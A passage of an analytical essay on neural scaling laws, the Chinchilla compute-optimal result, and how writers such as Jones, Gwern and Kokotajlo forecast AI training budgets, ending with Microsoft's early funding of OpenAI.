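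To find out how loss depends on compute, researchers train many small models of different sizes for different lengths of time, and record the compute and the loss of each. For every level of compute they keep the best result. They plot these results on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and if the points fall on a straight line they fit a power law:

> loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^α, and therefore log(loss) = α log C₀ − α log C

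Here C is compute, C₀ is a constant, and the exponent α is the steepness of the line. The last step is to extend the line to more compute than anyone has used and read off the loss, though there is no mathematical guarantee that the line stays straight that far.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls with more training data, rather than more compute. They divided the data for each task into random samples, each about twice the size of the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each sample they searched for the model size with the lowest error. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. Error followed a power law in all four fields they tried, but the steepness varied. Halving the error takes about nine times as much data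 in image classification and about 39,000 times as much in predicting the next word. A better network design reduced the error at every amount of data but did not make the power law steeper.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to compute. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, provided the other two were not in short supply, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of width to depth 40-fold and the loss moved by only a few percent. They also gave a handy rule for compute:

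> compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Nine months later Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried transformers of up to about a billion parameters on images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. The curves had the same form with a constant added:

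> loss = L∞ + (C₀ ÷ C)^α

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability in the data, and only the second term shrinks. Even the largest language models still had losses too far above L∞ for a meaningful estimate of its value.

| Work | Task | What grows | Exponent | Effect of 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | image classification | data | 0.309 | error falls 76% |
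| Hestness and colleagues | speech recognition | data | 0.299 | error falls 75% |
| Hestness and colleagues | translation | data | 0.128 | error falls 45% |
| Hestness and colleagues | next word | data | 0.066 | loss falls 26% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | next token | data | 0.095 | loss falls 35% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | next token | parameters | 0.076 | loss falls 30% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | next token | compute | 0.050 | loss falls 21% |
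| Henighan and colleagues | images, 32 × 32 pixels | compute | 0.10 | reducible loss falls 37% |
| Henighan and colleagues | video | compute | 0.14 | reducible loss falls 48% |
| Henighan and colleagues | mathematics | compute | 0.17 | reducible loss falls 54% |

The last rows refer to reducible loss, which can be a small part of the total. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted formula gives a loss of 3.16 after one petaFLOPS-day of training, of which 3.13 is irreducible. Using a hundred times as much compute removes more than half of the reducible part but lowers the total loss by only 0.6 percent.

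### The bill for a 21 percent cut

With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a hundred times as much compute multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.794, which is the 21 percent cut in the table. Doubling compute cuts the loss by 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats at GPT-3's compute and 1.40 nats at a hundred times that. The typical probability that the model gives to the right next token therefore rises from about 17 to 25 percent.

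If GPT-3's training run cost $4.6 million, a run large enough to achieve this improvement would cost $460 million at the same prices. If GPT-3's run cost only $2.3 million, the larger run would cost $230 million. A large technology company could have afforded either sum in 2020. A second cut of 21 percent would cost another hundred times as much, or $23 billion to $46 billion, which is more than the $20 billion that Carey took as a company's limit. A company could therefore afford one such step but not two, unless compute became much cheaper.

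A training run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's would have been too large for Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to predict safely. They expected the law to fail at or before roughly 10,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 took about 3,640, so the larger run would take about 364,000, well past the upper end of that range.

### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 was a test of the extrapolation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, though they noted a possible slight bend in the curve.

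Before GPT-3, developers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text they gave the model and left its parameters unchanged. With this "few-shot" method, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The best fine-tuned system in their comparison scored 68.0 percent, even though it could look things up. Larger models also gained more from seeing examples.

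GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, countered a specific criticism of scaling. Other researchers had observed that doubling model size between two recent record holders improved the score by only 1.5 percent, and they wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3, which was ten times the size of the larger record holder, raised the best score from 68 to 76 percent without examples and to 86 percent with them. Some test passages were in GPT-3's training data, but its score on the rest was within half a percentage point of its overall score.

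GPT-3's results were uneven, though. On Natural Questions, another question-answering test, it scored 29.9 percent, against 36.6 percent for a much smaller fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. The few-shot method probably matters more to the economics of a large run than any single score. A model that takes instructions in plain text can spread the cost of one run over many uses, so it earns that cost back faster than a model that needs a new data set and more training for each use.

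### From lower error to more capital

The argument from a scaling law to higher spending has four premises:

1. Loss keeps falling as compute grows.
2. A lower loss brings useful abilities.
3. Those abilities bring revenue.
4. Revenue, or the prospect of it, brings capital for the next run.

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues linked advances in deep learning (DL), the use of many-layered neural networks, to rising investment. They wrote in their introduction that better designs, more data and more compute improve products and win users, which "drives increased DL development investments." They offered this as background, and their experiments tested only the first step.

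By the end of 2020, there was good evidence that training a model with more compute lowered its loss. The pattern held for several kinds of data and, for text, up to GPT-3's scale. It was reasonable to expect at least the next tenfold increase in compute to lower the loss further.

Kaplan and colleagues explicitly left for later work the question of whether a lower loss helps with real tasks, and warned that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image-generating models to classify images, and found that classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had nearly reached its floor. Their mathematics results were less encouraging. On problems harder than those in training, a larger model did better only to the extent that it had reached a lower loss in training. Together with GPT-3, these results are fair support for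 the second premise as a generalization. But developers had no formula for predicting which ability would appear at which loss, which they would need to plan a product.

The scaling papers contained very little about revenue. Brown and colleagues named possible uses such as completing code, helping with grammar and improving search engines, but didn't estimate what anyone would pay for them. They called models of GPT-3's size expensive and inconvenient to run, although they estimated that the electricity to generate 100 pages of text cost only a few cents. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, but what customers paid is a different kind of evidence from what the papers provided.

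The papers did not discuss investors, but their findings were relevant to the risk of investing. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, and before scaling laws it had little idea how well that model would perform. Hestness and colleagues recommended scaling as a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which depends on someone having a good idea. If the model's loss is predictable, the buyer's remaining risk is mainly that the second or third premise is wrong. This makes a large investment easier to justify to a board, though it could still be a bad investment.

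Lohn and Musser's CSET paper illustrates the limits of this evidence for forecasting. They used OpenAI's formulas to estimate the cost of the next big model and still expected progress to shift away from using ever more compute, which the formulas did not contradict. To reach a different view, they would have needed evidence about revenue and capital, or a belief in the scaling hypothesis, which claims far more than anyone had measured.

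### Diminishing returns and limited data

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined similar curves and concluded that progress through ever more compute could not be sustained. They gathered 1,058 research papers and compared each system's error with the compute it used. By their estimate, the compute needed on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, grows as the ninth power of performance, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 13.9. At that rate, halving the error takes about 500 times as much compute.

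Thompson and colleagues argued from theory that the computation needed for training rises with at least the fourth power of the factor by which error is reduced. In general, halving a statistical error takes four times as much data. A very flexible network needs parameters in proportion to its data, so it must also be four times as large. The computation depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of 16, or 2⁴. Because real systems did worse than this, Thompson and colleagues saw room for better methods, but they thought the existing ones were fast becoming unaffordable. A second estimate, based on the hardware used, was that lowering the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would raise the cost of training from about $1 million to $100 billion.

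Thompson and colleagues also published this objection as an MIT research brief in 2020. A version in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum prompted a discussion among AI researchers, which AIhub published as *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021).

Yet OpenAI's own scaling law was, if anything, less favorable than the one Thompson and colleagues reported. An exponent of 0.05 means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of the factor by which loss is reduced, although loss and error rate are different measures, so the comparison is loose. Kaplan and colleagues said that a power law implies diminishing returns. The two groups largely agreed about the curve but disagreed about whether a small improvement was worth a great deal of money. Thompson and colleagues estimated the cost of reaching ambitious error rates, which shows that nobody will pay to reach those targets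 by existing methods. But a company deciding on its next model needs only the next affordable improvement to be worth its price, and Thompson and colleagues had no more evidence on that question than OpenAI did.

The other objection was that training data might run out. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing a compute budget, most extra compute should go into a larger model, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only about 3.5 times as much data. For GPT-3, that would mean going from 300 billion tokens to about a trillion. The web collection used for GPT-3 already contained nearly a trillion words before filtering, so data supply did not look like an urgent problem in 2020.

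But the slow growth in data caused a different problem. Under Kaplan and colleagues' data law, loss could fall only as C^−0.03 with so little new text, while their compute law had it falling as C^−0.05. The limit of about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days is the point where the two laws cross, beyond which the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allow. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction with images and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

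### Chinchilla, read two ways

In March 2022 the balance turned out to have been wrong all along. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

> loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the irreducible loss. The middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. A fixed amount of compute fixes the product of N and D, so reducing one term increases the other, and the best split minimizes their sum. All three methods found that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times, whereas the older rule recommended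 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled training. Developers follow a schedule that makes the adjustments to a network smaller as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and taken some losses from partway through it. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule set for their length, which biased the results toward larger models.

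To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best system to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. The direct evidence at this scale came from a single pair of models, but the gap between them was wide and appeared on almost every test.

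The obvious lesson was that models had become too big. Under the new rule, a model trained with GPT-3's compute should have about 50 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A model a quarter of Gopher's size is also far cheaper to run, which weakens Brown and colleagues' complaint about the cost of use. Someone who measured progress by parameter counts could conclude that the race for scale was over.

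The same results supported much larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how much compute would justify a model of a given size. For a model the size of GPT-3, it was 12 to 14 times what OpenAI had used, and for one about the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, around 40 times what Microsoft and Nvidia had used. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times GPT-3's compute. If GPT-3's compute cost $4.6 million, that would cost about $1.9 billion. The model would also need 21 trillion tokens, which made the worry about data much more serious than under the old rule.

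The second reading fits the later record of training runs better, but the first was not a mistake. When each dollar buys more improvement, a buyer can spend less for the same quality or more for higher quality, and the formula doesn't determine which. Chinchilla came too late to count as a signal from before 2022, but it shows that Lohn and Musser were very lucky with their estimate for GPT-4. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, a model of the size Lohn and Musser assumed would need roughly 1,000 times the compute they calculated.

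### Whether the fitted laws held

Later work has confirmed the equal-growth rule more firmly than the exact numbers. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published three-term formula fit them poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, nevertheless counts that work as a reproduction of the main result. The survey also reports that the result held under sizable changes to its inputs, citing *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). These checks concern how to divide a compute budget. It is harder to check whether a model like Grok 4 lies on a line fitted in 2020 or 2022, because that requires comparable loss figures for the largest runs.

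Kaplan and colleagues' first law correctly predicted that loss falls with compute, but its advice on model size did not hold up. Developers have since deliberately moved away from Chinchilla's ratio too. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this ignores the cost of serving users afterwards. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, a developer that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends and save money each time someone uses it. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, released in 2024, was trained on about 1,875. Training LLaMA-3 8B, with its 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, although the model is less than a twentieth of the size.

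## Researchers and writers who predicted bigger budgets

The scaling laws describe only how loss falls with compute, so a company can accept them without expecting much from its next model. The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that making neural networks larger, with more data and compute, is enough to produce much more general abilities. Several people defended this hypothesis in public before 2022, but most of them did not also predict that somebody would pay for the larger models. That is a separate financial claim, because the technical one can be true for years before anybody pays.

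### Texts that claimed only that scale works

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Go followed 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar histories. Sutton expected the pattern to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper, and massively more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

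Sutton's lesson does not require anyone to spend more, since a laboratory with a fixed budget would see it come true as chips improved. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, bigger budgets added far more compute than the cheaper operations behind Sutton's lesson did.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave the fullest defense of the scaling hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Once researchers have a design that scales, Gwern argued, they can train larger versions, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on many hard tasks. A language model first learns spelling and common words, which reduces its loss quickly. Later reductions are tiny and much harder to achieve. By Gwern's illustrative figures, always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, lowers loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who is alive in a story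 lowers it by even less. If these last reductions require reasoning, Gwern argued, a modest cut in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

Gwern admitted to finding this argument unconvincing before GPT-3 and expecting the gains to fade at around 100 billion parameters. Extending the curve to a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute gave a predicted loss of about 1.24, down from GPT-3's 1.73. Gwern did not know what abilities would come with that lower loss, and knew of nobody who did.

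Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were the best-known believers inside a laboratory. Gwern quotes Sutskever in the summer of 2019 promising that a network with enough compute and data "will do amazing things", which is again a technical claim. Amodei was the lead author of OpenAI's 2018 post on compute, which came closer to a financial claim. It extrapolated spending but did not argue that bigger runs would earn back their cost.

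The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1998 forecasts Gwern admired, believed in scale but expected AI budgets to stay small. He thought AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was powerful enough, because nobody would lend the field a supercomputer.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, separated the question of what developers could achieve with far more compute from the question of when they would have it. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that developers could spend 10³⁵ FLOP on projects that really took 10²³. He estimated a 90 percent chance that this would lead, within five years, to AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. For the second question, he relied on a model by the researcher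 Ajeya Cotra, which treats growth in spending separately.

### Jones's argument for a hundredfold jump

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Andy Jones explicitly predicted bigger AI budgets in *Are we in an AI overhang?* He defined an overhang as a period when people could already build far more capable AI but haven't realized it. Jones feared that the world was in one and that GPT-3 had just shown people what they could build. He thought it would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

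Jones called GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, though he did not estimate any revenue. He put its cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labor. At that compute cost, a run 100 times larger would cost $500 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which he rounded to $100 billion for the three together. Jones thought a company could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on such a run, which is 2.5 percent of one company's yearly total for both. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. He wrote that executives only had to stop seeing language models as blue-sky research and start asking how soon they would make a profit.

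Jones also estimated upper and lower limits for the price of compute. The upper limit, about $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day, assumed a $10,000 chip running at 30 trillion operations a second for a year. The lower limit, $25, assumed a $1,000 gaming card running at its highest speed. He doubted anyone could achieve that price but considered it a useful bound. On the estimates given earlier, GPT-4's final run cost about $170 per petaFLOPS-day and Grok 4's about $85, both between his limits.

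Jones also considered obstacles other than money, and several did not worry him. A model 1,000 times GPT-3's size would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Generating a page with such a model would cost about $2, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. Competition might drive profits toward zero, since no patent protects a trained model, but he thought there was enough human work to replace for many companies to profit.

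He was less sure about three other obstacles. Models needed to handle longer texts, and the computation this took rose with the square of the length. Linking 500,000 chips would be a different problem from linking 500. Chips were also scarce, since by his figures a single hundredfold run would take about as many as Nvidia's data-center business sold in a quarter. He conceded that each obstacle might take longer than a few months to solve, which gave good reason to doubt his timing.

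Jones's forecast for growth beyond a thousandfold increase depended on how capable the resulting model was. If it was plainly better than people at a wide range of work, ordinary investors would fund the next step, and the largest models might eventually absorb a substantial share of world output. Otherwise, growth would fall back to the rate at which chips improved.

### What followed Jones's post

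The compute figures for the first two runs below come from their parameter and training token counts, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The other two figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Run | Announced | Months after Jones's post | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 17 | 1.6 times |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 21 | 8 times |
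| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 32 | 64 times |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 60 | 1,600 times |

Jones later took 18 months as the upper limit of "measured in months". A hundredfold increase in 18 months means doubling every 2.7 months, which is faster than the 3.4-month trend that the stall forecasters called unsustainable. No public run had reached even ten times GPT-3's compute by then. At the six-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues measured for AI systems in general, a hundredfold increase takes 40 months, and GPT-4 came fairly close to that pace. (OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, about two years after the post, but outsiders could not know that.)

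Jones did much better on size and affordability. GPT-4's hardware, at an estimated $800 million, came close to the $1 billion he had in mind, although the training run used up only a small part of that value. Runs far beyond a hundredfold followed, as he expected. But the first company to come close to what he predicted was OpenAI, which had trained GPT-3, rather than one of the rivals he expected GPT-3 to spur into action.

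Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything near 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger but thought a hundredfold jump was very unlikely within his 18-month window. He had mistaken his own extreme reaction to GPT-3 for a roughly typical one, and convincing the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected.

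This diagnosis is fair, and it also applies to Carey. Carey had used the budgets of large companies to calculate when growth must stop, and Jones used them to argue that a jump was imminent. Although both had good figures for what a company could afford, they had no way to estimate when it would decide to spend that much.

### Why the richest laboratories held back

Gwern was more doubtful than Jones about that decision. A model with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, a range that later included GPT-4's training run. Even scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would cost at most about 1 percent as much as the Manhattan Project. Yet Gwern thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophy, much less start an arms race.

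Gwern has kept editing the essay, so its dated remarks are the best evidence of what it contained at the time. One is from October 26, 2020, five months after GPT-3's announcement. No comparable model had come near GPT-3, and none had even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG. (Gwern excluded models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time, which are much cheaper to enlarge.)

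Gwern attributed this inaction to what each laboratory believed. Google Brain, Google's in-house AI laboratory, was too focused on practical, short-term results, and enlarged models mainly when it could see a use for them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis. It thought it had to invent the components of intelligence one at a time, guided by neuroscience, and would pay for scale only once a component worked. Because it had Google's money, it didn't need to bet everything on one idea. OpenAI lacked that money and DeepMind's staff and could not win by DeepMind's method, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. Gwern argued that OpenAI's rivals could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

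Facebook offers some support for this. Its chief technology officer recalled in Fortune (2020) that the company had long avoided research not tied directly to a product and had at first been reluctant to create an AI laboratory. Jerome Pesenti, who ran its AI work by then, disliked the term "artificial general intelligence". A company with those attitudes was unlikely to be the first to build a giant language model, though neither fact shows that Facebook had considered and rejected one.

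A reader of Jones's post offered a more mundane explanation. GPT-3 was probably much more expensive to run than whatever Gmail used to suggest text, and the extra accuracy might not be worth much. Somebody at Google with the authority to spend $15 million would have to believe in a large market, and perhaps nobody did. An outsider could hardly tell this apart from Gwern's account, since a rich laboratory would do nothing in either case. But if Gwern was right that belief was the obstacle, a rival's success could remove it quickly, whereas a company that doubted the market would wait for paying customers.

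Beliefs about scaling changed faster than Gwern had expected. Asked again two years later in the same discussion, Gwern judged that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously toward scaling since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly, while Facebook's laboratory still seemed to be moving toward it reluctantly. In October 2025 Gwern added the answer "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. The actual delay was between what Jones had expected, which was that the large companies would react within months, and what Gwern had expected, which was that most of them would not react until it was too late.

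### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) is the other text from before 2022 that made predictions about money for specific years. He wrote a year-by-year story of the future, making each year the most plausible continuation of the one before. In his account of 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's output. Revenue recovers the training cost within about a year, and venture capitalists put large sums into startups whose products mostly don't work yet.

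In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier (2026) counted both his cost and revenue predictions as correct and noted that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023. The revenue prediction was remarkable for its date. Whether the cost prediction was correct depends on the accounting, because "hundreds of millions" fits the price of GPT-4's hardware but is far too high for the final training run.

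Kokotajlo was one of the most bullish writers of 2021, but even he expected the largest training runs to stop growing for a while. In his story, the largest run stays at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 while companies spend their money refining the models they have, and by 2025 making models bigger is no longer fashionable. His compute figure for 2024 was reasonable, since it is not far above Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that year. But Grok 4 used ten times Kokotajlo's figure a year later. He also wrote that he expected willingness to spend to grow a bit less than Cotra expected.

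For 2026, he described a new chip shortage, an influx of capital and stock investors excited about AI. He was right about the direction of total AI investment, though he gave no dollar amount.

### "Nobody can afford that"

Pesenti took the opposite view in December 2019, although he agreed that larger systems behave better and solve broader tasks. Fudzilla (2019) quoted him as saying that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year. An experiment might cost seven figures now, he said, but would never cost nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He said researchers in most areas had to start weighing costs against benefits. He had been more careful that July, when he told a conference audience that compute would keep growing, but more slowly than tenfold a year, according to VentureBeat (2019).

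The July statement was right. The claim about nine figures was wrong by 2025, when Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million. Jones's arithmetic had already shown why, since a few hundred million dollars was about 1 percent of what one of these companies spent each year on research and capital projects. An outsider could have looked up those budgets in 2019, as Carey had in 2018.

Sceptics had a better argument when they questioned whether the spending would pay off. They asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, employed many of the best researchers and owned enormous numbers of chips, had not built a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 if it was such an obvious bargain. Another reader of Jones's post observed that vast amounts of compute would also have improved the algorithms of 1997, but the result might still have been useless. Perhaps AI was already good enough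 for most of its real uses, and further improvement would not pay for itself. The plateau in the compute record fitted this view well, and neither Jones nor Gwern had sales figures to counter it.

One reply in the discussion was that even if there is a 30 percent chance that Google is right to hold back, there is a 70 percent chance to be first with a technology worth a trillion dollars, and a company would be mad not to risk a billion on that. The arithmetic is correct, but with those payoffs it would justify the bet at any probability above 0.1 percent, and a large company hears many proposals that could be defended the same way. The trillion-dollar prize was also an assumption, and Jones's own point about competition weakened it, since a company that can't protect its model may not keep the profit.

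Gwern argued that GPT-3 looked expensive only because people compared it with a single research project, when it gave users the equivalent of hundreds of specialized models for the price of one. Each of those models would otherwise have needed its own researchers, data and training runs. In 2020 it was still unclear whether users would pay enough to justify a much larger model.

The two camps agreed on more than their tone suggests. Gwern estimated that matching people at predicting text might take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, somebody would train that model by 2027. Gwern called this kind of result a good reason to think the trend must break down soon, and Lohn and Musser later used the same reasoning in the CSET paper.

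### How much these voices should have counted

Their predictions were only partly independent. Gwern set out the same account of the laboratories in a comment under Jones's post. Kokotajlo cited Gwern in March 2021, and he told Collier that he made his spending predictions by looking at Cotra's work and extrapolating. All of them relied on OpenAI's scaling papers and on GPT-3. An outsider who treated their predictions as five or six separate judgments would have counted the same evidence several times.

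Sutskever and Amodei had an interest in promoting larger models, since OpenAI had set up a for-profit company to take in investment and needed investors to believe in scale. That is a reason to discount what they said about how well larger models would work. Their statements were better evidence about spending, because they would train a bigger model as soon as somebody gave them the money. Jones, Gwern and Kokotajlo were not selling models, but they wrote largely for readers who worried about dangerous AI, and an alarming forecast attracts attention from such readers. Pesenti had the opposite incentive, because he ran AI research at a company that would have had to pay for the larger models.

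Earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI gave outsiders reason for caution. IBM had promoted Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a tool for medicine, but a leading cancer center in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million. Pesenti had held leadership roles on the Watson team, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*. Self-driving cars were a larger example. By late 2019, companies that had promised fleets of robot taxis had become much vaguer about when they would arrive. Kokotajlo compared the excitement in his imagined 2023 to "self-driving cars and drone delivery all over again".

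These two cases are a poor base rate for forecasting spending, though. They show that AI products often arrive late or disappoint, which affects whether investors get their money back, but they don't show that investors stop investing. Venture capitalists put nearly $40 billion into AI companies in 2018, about twice as much as the year before, and Waymo was still raising billions in 2020 after years of delay. If anything, the precedent suggested that a promising demonstration could attract large sums well before any profit. It was weaker evidence about spending on the largest training runs, because the earlier money went mostly into companies, staff and vehicles.

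People have since remembered the successful forecasters generously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, "He got it all right", and then immediately lists exceptions, such as the date of the American restrictions on chip exports. Kokotajlo himself says that he got lucky with the exact years and overestimated how fast the industry would build new chip factories. A fair count should also include Jones's post, which came from the same circle, used similar evidence and missed its date badly.

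There were only two dated financial forecasts, too few to tell skill from luck. One got the timing wrong, and the other was right about 2023 but wrong about 2025. A careful outsider in 2021 had little reason to trust these writers' dates. But the outsider did not need to trust Jones to see, from the budgets he cited, that large companies could afford the next few steps.

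## Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, 2016 to 2022

Before 2022, outsiders had little evidence about how companies that could afford larger training runs decided whether to pay for them. Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is the best-documented case. Court records released up to 2026 contain many of the emails behind it, so readers can now compare what the two companies announced with what their executives were writing at the time.

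Most of the private material comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose as a nonprofit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and described them as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. His lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft was after profit and control, so emails about money and power are probably overrepresented. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whose reading of the documents is right.

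| Date | Public at the time | Private at the time | Private part disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | OpenAI moves most large experiments to Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI pays $10 million for $60 million of computing | 2026 |
| June to August 2017 | | OpenAI asks for 10,000 servers and Microsoft declines | 2026 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces that it will need billions of dollars | | |
| June 2019 | | Microsoft's technology chief warns that it is years behind Google | 2024 |
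| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Microsoft gets an option to invest another $1 billion | 2026 |
| May 2020 | Microsoft announces a supercomputer built for OpenAI | | |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive license to GPT-3 | | |
| March 2021 | | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more | January 2023 |
| April 2022 | | Microsoft's chief executive worries about becoming the next IBM | 2026 |
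| Summer 2022 | | Talks begin on a further $10 billion | October 2022, in the press |

### A customer at a discount

OpenAI did its early research on computing rented from Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was smaller and trying to catch up. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing from Microsoft over three years. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) gives the terms as $10 million for $60 million worth of computing, which is also a $50 million discount.

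The public announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft* (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, 2016), did not mention a price. It stated that OpenAI would soon use "thousands to tens of thousands" of Azure machines to run more experiments and train larger models. Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016) presented the partnership as a shared wish to make AI available to everyone. An internal Microsoft slide deck from that August described a chance to win a famous customer from Amazon and draw attention to Azure's new graphics chips. Microsoft was mainly buying publicity, so an outsider would have been wrong to take the partnership as a sign of its faith in large models.

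In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for far more computing power. OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, and thought it needed 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. In August Altman told Microsoft that the computing would cost about $300 million at Azure's list prices, and that OpenAI could pay only part of that. The total was more than eight times what AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost at Google's list prices, although it covered a whole project rather than a single run.

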